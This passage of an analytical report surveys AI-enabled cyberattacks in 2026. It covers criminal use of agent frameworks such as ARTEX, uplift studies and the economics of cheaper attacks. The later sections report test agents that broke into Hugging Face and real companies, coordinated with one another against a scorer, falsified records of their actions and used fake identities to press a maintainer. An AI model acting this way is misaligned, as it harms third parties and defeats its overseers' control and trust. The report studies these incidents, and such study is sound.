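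Many of the known cases involve ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November, which Infosecurity Magazine summarised in *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). According to the FBI, various attackers had used ARTEX since August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors, and some had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The FBI considers ARTEX especially effective against systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals, staff tools and old services, and warns that it lets people with little expertise carry out complex attacks.

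ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one, such as the American models Claude and GPT or the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. On the installations that the FBI could tie to attackers, Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails. ARTEX's developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition are still circulating. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, though IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that it is unclear from this count how many belonged to criminals.

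iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code agents to attack three South Korean banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly carried out with ARTEX.

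The best documented ARTEX attack was on ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers gained control of the identities that ConnectWise's cloud applications used to sign in to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Agents then tried those identities on more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that customers have within Microsoft's cloud.

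Outlets disagree about what the figure of more than 2,250 tenants counts. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI alert and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) both say the compromise enabled "access" to that many tenants, but IBTimes UK says the figure counts attempted sign-ins. Huntress, a security company that was watching some of the affected customers, offers firmer numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later it had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300. In at least one tenant, an application had given itself the highest administrator role.

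The public evidence doesn't show how much of this the AI did. Microsoft says ARTEX sped up the scanning, password guessing and abuse of application identities. All of the more than 151,000 password guesses, on 327 accounts, failed. The attackers did the damage with stolen identities, and nobody has established how they got them. Huntress saw the attackers move through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which it took as a sign of "a script working from a target list". A conventional program could have done that without AI. The AI may have mattered more in preparing the campaign and in deciding what to do inside each tenant. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of Storm-0940's targeting across the wider campaign failed, although the group secured lasting high-level access at many organisations.

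Press accounts differ even more about VAPOR PANDA, the China-linked group whose human operator steered ARTEX at key points. The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike found about 140 breached targets in 11 days. iAfrica, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The figure of 140 may include targets that the group attacked without getting in, and AI has made attacks much easier to attempt.

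An agent's own records are also weak evidence that a breach took place, since Claude reported false successes to GTG-1002. Amazon runs decoy systems to attract attackers, and between 3 October and 5 November these captured records of ARTEX agents at work. Most of the activity was theft of access to AI models, and one campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved and, as IBTimes UK notes, could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

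Attackers have used other frameworks in the same way. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google has confirmed that attackers used CAIRN and PentAGI against live targets. One attacker used a customised version of PentAGI from August to early October 2026 to probe many Asian organisations for weaknesses. Google had first written about the two frameworks, and ARTEX, on 30 October.

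### exploit_agent and the missing approval

Google's reports during 2026 show people handing one task after another to AI. The criminals behind the AI-developed zero-day exploit that Google disclosed in May still planned to launch it themselves. Their own mistakes and Google's early discovery may have prevented the attack, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

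By September, AI agents were carrying out attacks, although a person still made the initial break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. From those systems, agents scanned for more targets and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google still said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets.

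A campaign against PaperCut, print-management software used by many companies and schools, falls somewhere in between. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates* (2026) reports that an attacker began exploiting two PaperCut flaws four days after their disclosure in late August and took over 440 servers in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the whole network at twelve victims, in the fastest case within five minutes. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, thinks the attacker probably used AI to write and test the exploits. It infers this from the evidence left behind, as nobody has recovered the attacker's conversations with a model.

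The next case, two months later, was exploit_agent, which Google presented as automation "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from a server that the system's operator had left exposed to the internet. According to Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026), the server's contents included an analysis of access controls in Spectra, a plugin for WordPress websites. It also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and for removing back doors left by rival criminals.

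Google also found stolen data on the server, and traces of victims suggested that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV notes that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to any of the thefts. The operator may have stolen the data by other means and only stored it there. The operator's identity is also unknown. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, but Cybersecurity360 does not consider this reliable proof of the operator's origin. One comment, quoted by Help Net Security, described the keys to the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the server may have held an early trial.

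This evidence supports a narrower claim than TechRadar's headline phrase, "fully autonomous cyberattack". A person still set up exploit_agent, but it then went ahead with an exploit without waiting for a person, which was new. GTG-1002's framework had stopped and waited at that point.

Google's "first" also means the first that Google has seen. Anthropic's September report had already described a comparable system. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, ran agents that found and exploited flaws in live web applications in the same process, without human supervision. exploit_agent added constant monitoring for new fixes. The change in Google's position between September and November is therefore only a rough guide to when such attacks began. Google found exploit_agent because its operator was careless, and a more careful criminal might have run something similar for months unnoticed.

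### What the public count measures

Miessler's *AI Hacking Incidents* database gives the broadest view of the trend. As of 17 November 2026, it listed 289 incidents since January 2023. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a human in 197. "On its own" refers only to the execution of the attack, because the database tracks attackers who used AI.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work, alone or semi-autonomously | Share |
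|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Each incident also has a grade for the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI at all. An incident is "confirmed" if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was involved and has direct evidence, such as the provider's records or recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from what the attackers left behind, such as code that looks machine-written. It is "suspected" if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, or if the only basis is the attacker's own claim. The database has 146 confirmed incidents, 110 strong and 33 suspected. Even a "confirmed" grade doesn't indicate how much of the work the AI did, which is often more contentious, as the argument over GTG-1002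 showed.

Of the 289 entries, 201 also depend on a single publisher, 57 have two or more independent publishers, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Since 170 entries include no model name, the figures are weak evidence of which company's models attackers prefer.

The database counts published reports because no one can count the attacks themselves. Each entry is one operation that a company, a government or the press wrote up, whether it had one victim or several hundred. The database leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, attacks that victims kept quiet and attacks in which investigators saw no sign of AI. Companies such as Anthropic and Google now publish regular reports on misuse of AI, and part of the rise from 80 incidents to 177 surely reflects their greater effort. The database also includes fraud, and many of the early entries involve cloned voices and faked video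 calls, with no AI breaking into a computer.

The growing share of attacks that AI carried out is more informative than the total, since a general increase in reporting would not by itself change the proportions. However, reporters and security firms favour novelty, and in 2026 an autonomous attack was more newsworthy than a phishing email polished by a chatbot. The 45% therefore probably overstates how often attackers who use AI let it do the attacking. The move away from pure assistance is harder to attribute to this preference, because none of the 32 reports from 2023 and 2024 describes an AI doing the attack work, even though such a case would have been even bigger news then.

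## How much does AI add to what attackers could already do?

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. The AI's share of the work is a poor guide to uplift. A skilled criminal who has an AI do 90% of a break-in might have managed it alone a week later, while a beginner who asks for help with one step might never have got past that step alone. Measuring uplift requires comparing what an attacker did with AI to what they would have done without it, and a report of a real attack covers only the first.

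Nobody knows how far GTG-10007, the espionage group that included two computing undergraduates, would have got with ordinary tools. Anthropic reports that one of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking, so AI may have added less than their student status suggests. Anthropic believes that a year earlier campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. That is an informed guess, and outsiders can't check it.

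Anthropic considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from one step to the next, and scale is how many victims the attacker can handle. Depth is roughly how much the attacker can do to each victim, including work beyond the attacker's own knowledge. An attacker can gain on one measure and not the others. One criminal group found a method that worked on an AI company and repeated it, with slight changes, against about thirty such companies in four days, which is mostly a gain in scale. The lone hacktivist who attacked European political organisations gained depth by building a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records, a job for a software team. Timestamps in logs show how quickly an attacker moved, but not how long the same attacker would have taken without AI.

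### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Studying many attackers at once avoids some of the problems of single cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The study included only accounts with enough detail to show which methods the person had used, so it is not a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic caught.

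The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by goal, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. ATT&CK calls these goals tactics, and the accounts produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of them. Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 people, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

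Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, but multiplying would give zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. Anthropic wanted to catch such people early, so it added them instead. As a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Only the points for the model's contribution are closely related to uplift.

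The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The way the study groups scores may also exaggerate the change, because the line between low and medium risk falls near the middle of the distribution, where a small increase in scores moves many accounts across it.

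What people asked Claude to do changed less. Requests to find out which user accounts exist on a system, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, and requests for automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing requests fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift towards later stages of an attack subtle, and the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves of the year.

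The study also found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation). Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. That is a stronger conclusion than the data support, because the risk score doesn't measure uplift and skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding a ban. Their observation about GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group from 2025, is more convincing. The group scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its agent framework linked those techniques into one operation.

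Anthropic can't see people who use other companies' models, people who run open-weight models (which anyone can download) on their own machines, or Claude users it failed to catch. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the data therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. The FBI's finding that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations suggests that the gap in Anthropic's data is large. The data may overstate what ordinary attackers are doing, since the study left out accounts with too little activity to analyse.

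### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can estimate how much AI adds by running a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average, and then compare how they do.

AISI commissioned the most relevant trial from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges involved moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three complete attack chains, in which each step depended on the one before.

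AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimated effects on completion as generally not statistically significant, and the same is true of the differences in speed.

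A trial of this size can miss a large effect, so a result that is "not significant" does not mean that AI had no effect. In a made-up example with 40 novices in each group, where 20% finished the chain without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to more than 37 points. The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants to finish, their slower times would make the gain in speed look smaller than it was.

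Novices benefited most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. The models' refusals held people back. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards, and a criminal using a model without refusals might have gained more.

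These results were soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most of the people in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours with a chatbot. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

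This test of agents had no control group and no novices. It also changed two things at once by using newer models and letting them run commands themselves as agents. At least one model built on progress that another had left on the target system. But these problems seem too small to explain how an agent could solve challenges that nearly everyone had failed a few months earlier. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what novices could not do in 2025.

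No known controlled trial has tested hacking with models released in 2026. Repeating the RAND trial with one of these models would probably reveal little, because the AI group would solve almost everything and the measured uplift would mostly reflect how often the group without AI failed. A useful trial would need harder targets and, as RAND recommends, defenders who respond.

Better tasks would not remove all the difficulties. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. Several of the problems they describe affect any estimate of uplift for attackers:

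- Real criminals don't volunteer for experiments, so researchers use stand-ins. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), for example, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them security experts, to test how much its Llama 3 model would help attackers.
- People in the group without AI may use it anyway, and it is hard to say what "without AI" should mean when AI is part of many everyday tools.
- A model can change during a study. One researcher preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests.
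- Participants get better at using AI over time, so a result can be out of date within months even if the model stays the same.

The answer also depends on whether the baseline is an attacker with no AI or one who already has last year's model. The second baseline is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to release a new model, but it can be misleading when used repeatedly. If each model adds only a little to the one before, no single release looks dangerous, even if attackers end up far more capable than they were without AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. The argument over Anthropic's Mythos Preview was partly about baselines. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. An attacker who already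 had GPT-5.5 would presumably have gained little from Mythos Preview.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

The RAND trial tentatively suggests that novices gain more from AI, but data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes an analysis by Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions, of 1,078 teams attempting 36 challenges over three days. Among the 120 teams that used AI agents, experienced teams did much better than those without agents, but less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

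Both findings could be right. On an easy task an expert succeeds without AI, so only a novice has room to improve. On a harder task the AI makes mistakes that only an expert notices. GTG-1002's operators checked Claude's false reports of success, which a novice might have believed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people testing the strongest models in spring 2026 also found that the models might still need considerable human expertise to work well.

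The expert's advantage shrinks as models get better at checking their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into AISI's hardest simulated network every time, with one instruction and no expert guidance. How much a novice gains from AI therefore depends on which tasks current models can finish alone, and that set is growing fast. Learning to hack from AI is slower than having it do the task. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice using an AI hacking framework for almost a year and compared their performance with that of 29 earlier contestants. A year of practice would improve most people's hacking, so the study can't separate the AI's contribution from the effect of practice.

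### Cheaper attacks on more targets

Sceptics argue that none of this matters much, because most attackers log in with stolen passwords or use flaws that the victim never fixed. On this view, a model that can find zero-days adds nothing when a stolen password is enough. Google's researchers also found attackers using these methods in the intrusions they investigated. Anthropic agrees that the methods in its own cases are familiar and that none was wholly new. The closest to an exception was the hacktivist's use of an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, which worked on at least four sites.

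One argument is that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that human operators spend hours or days on the steps of an operation. Anthropic argues that AI reduces this labour while the possible gain stays about the same, so targets that were not worth the trouble become profitable.

In purely financial terms, an attack is worth attempting if the chance of success p multiplied by the gain G exceeds the cost c, so the smallest gain that justifies an attack is c/p. The figures below are invented for illustration, with the AI agent less likely to succeed than the person.

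| Illustrative figures | By hand | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's time per target | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of that time at $50 an hour | $500 | $10 |
| Cost of running the model | $0 | $20 |
| Total cost per target (c) | $500 | $30 |
| Chance of success (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Expected gain if a success brings $10,000 | $200 | $100 |
| Expected profit per target | −$300 | +$70 |
| Smallest gain that justifies an attack (c/p) | $25,000 | $3,000 |

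An attacker working by hand would ignore any organisation worth less than $25,000 to them. With the agent, they would try any worth more than $3,000, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. In 100 hours of work, they could try 10 targets by hand and expect 0.2 successes, or try 500 with the agent and expect five.

The conclusion depends on the assumed success rate and costs. If the agent's chance of success fell below 0.3%, attacking targets worth $10,000 would lose money, so basic security measures still matter. A well-protected network also costs more to attack. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network was $168, which would raise the smallest worthwhile gain to $17,800. But some attackers pay nothing for the model. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. Without the model's cost, the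 threshold in the table falls to $1,000.

Comparing AI with work by hand can also overstate what AI adds, because criminals have long used ordinary scripts to attack thousands of identical systems at almost no cost per target. AI can't make those attacks much cheaper. It should matter most where every network is a little different and somebody has to work out what to do next. Anthropic similarly argues that an unusual or obscure set-up no longer protects its owner, because a model can quickly work out how it functions. Organisations with valuable data and few security staff would be most exposed. IAPS names hospitals and schools as frequent targets that may struggle to keep up.

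If the argument is right, smaller organisations should make up a growing share of victims. Anthropic's cases were hand-picked, so they can't show whether this is happening. Easier break-ins also help a criminal only so far, because Anthropic finds that people still do much of the work of choosing targets, reviewing what they have stolen and turning it into money. If bargaining with each victim took 40 hours, the five successes in the example would require 200 hours of work, twice as long as the 500 attempts.

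## What have AI systems attacked without being told to?

In the attacks described so far, a person either picked the victims or built the system that did. In 2026 AI systems also broke into organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Nearly all the known cases happened while a company or a government body was testing how well a model could hack. To see the models' full ability, the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models then went beyond their assigned practice targets.

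Most of the evidence about motives comes from the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. When investigators write that an agent "believed" something, they mean that it wrote this in its chain of thought. That text may not include everything that caused the behavior.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must write a working exploit for a named software vulnerability. To prove success, it submits a hidden "flag" that the exploit should let it reach. The instructions said that only exploits of the named vulnerability counted.

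The agents in the attack ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The internal model ran about 95% of the agents.

Many of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of them, or 22%. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but they gained access to both. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on this improvised message board.

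In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. They were working for METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were not paid, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

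Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

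Hugging Face hosts a great deal of material about AI tests, and the agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the public internet, and shared them on the board. The break-in began the next day. OpenAI reports the following damage:

- The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data servers and took full control of at least one underlying machine.
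- They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.
- They got from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.
- They used an account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen material. They also took over a computing environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company.

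Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The attack slowed partly by chance when a large share of the agents, including the ones coordinating it, stopped running at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

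Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that an "autonomous AI agent" had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, but the alarm concerned something else. By then, agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of part of them. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

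Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. OpenAI says the people in charge of its incident response had not understood how significant the communication between agents was.

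### What the agents knew about the attack

About a week and a half after OpenAI's disclosure, METR and Redwood read the agents' chains of thought. One agent had written, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. The chains of thought contradict a suggestion in Fortune (2026), published a few days earlier, that the models might not have considered their behavior cheating.

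Few agents acted on such doubts. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers and did not, but it kept investigating with credentials it knew were stolen. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

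At least 20% of the agents also showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

This last finding is less certain than the others. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

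### Three real companies in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, and four of the six hit the same company.

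The tests were capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

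Each incident involved a different model, and the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
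- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It later realised that the machine had nothing to do with the challenge, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

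Mythos 5's reasoning shows that a model's correct suspicion that it is on the real internet may not stop it from acting. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. When real scanners began to install the package, it took them for part of the simulation.

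### Fake identities in a British government test

AISI found a case of its own in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

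In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Such supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions.

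AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation has found no resulting harm. AISI credits much of this to people's caution and says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no model escaped from its test environment here. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do with that access. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and Hugging Face had reported its intruder to the police before anyone knew that it came from OpenAI. These facts are hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools, which Pinsent Masons notes some commentators suspected.

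AISI later measured this kind of behavior in an entirely simulated setting. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

These percentages include only completed attacks, so the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill as well as any greater readiness to attack. AISI's Zero Energy tests also showed that Astra is far more skilled.

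### Cases in training and in ordinary use

Some unauthorised actions happened while OpenAI was still training its models. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to break into an internal server to get them and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing scientific file left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this. These tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so instructions to attack something can't fully explain the behaviour.

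The clearest example from ordinary use is the October incident at WorkOS, where an agent strayed from a security researcher's authorised test in ARTEX and took customer data, but someone had set that agent up to break into systems. AISI had written in its report on the July tests that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The WorkOS incident weakens that conclusion, but one case doesn't show how common such behavior is.

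Many cases are less dramatic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 incidents involving agents built by leading developers. Some agents defied their users' wishes, and others escaped from a test environment or made up results. Most of the reported harm comes from a few large incidents, but the behavior behind them, in which an agent works around an obstacle it was supposed to respect, appears to be fairly widespread.

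### Why the published rates differ so much

Claude broke into real organisations in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts break-ins at real organisations and the second counts unsanctioned actions.

| Test | What counts as a case | Runs with a case | Share |
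|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | Breaking into a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI in July, all seven models | Any action beyond the test's scope | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI in July, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI in July, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Completing a supply-chain attack on a simulated target | not given | 29.2% |
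| AISI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | not given | 6.3% |

Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. The most serious attempts AISI counted failed, so its rate might be close to zero if it included only successes. Anthropic's rate would probably be higher than 0.004% if it included failed attempts.

The agents' opportunities also differed. Every agent in AISI's exercise could use the internet. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude "could have obtained" access, and the company doesn't say how many had a working connection. If only one run in a hundred did, the rate among those runs would be about 0.4%. Claude may also have solved the challenge quickly in many runs and had no reason to look elsewhere. AISI's task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved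 within the rules.

The rate also depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of AISI's ten cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for the other. The remaining five models had no cases in 44 runs.

AISI's runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The ten cases are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate decisions would be. The problem is far greater in the Hugging Face case. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, yet nearly all of the agents already active on the message board joined in. The estimated attack rate could be 3% or 90%, depending on whether it includes the agents that never found the board.

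These figures show that uninstructed attacks are too frequent to dismiss as flukes when a capable model has a very hard task, an open connection and no classifiers. None of them measures how often an agent would attack someone in a normal office, with its usual safeguards and an ordinary task.

### Why did the models do it?

Four explanations have some support, and they could all be true. The models may have been optimizing for a test score. They may have treated everything as simulated. The testers may have configured the tests badly. Or the models may have tendencies that would persist in other settings.

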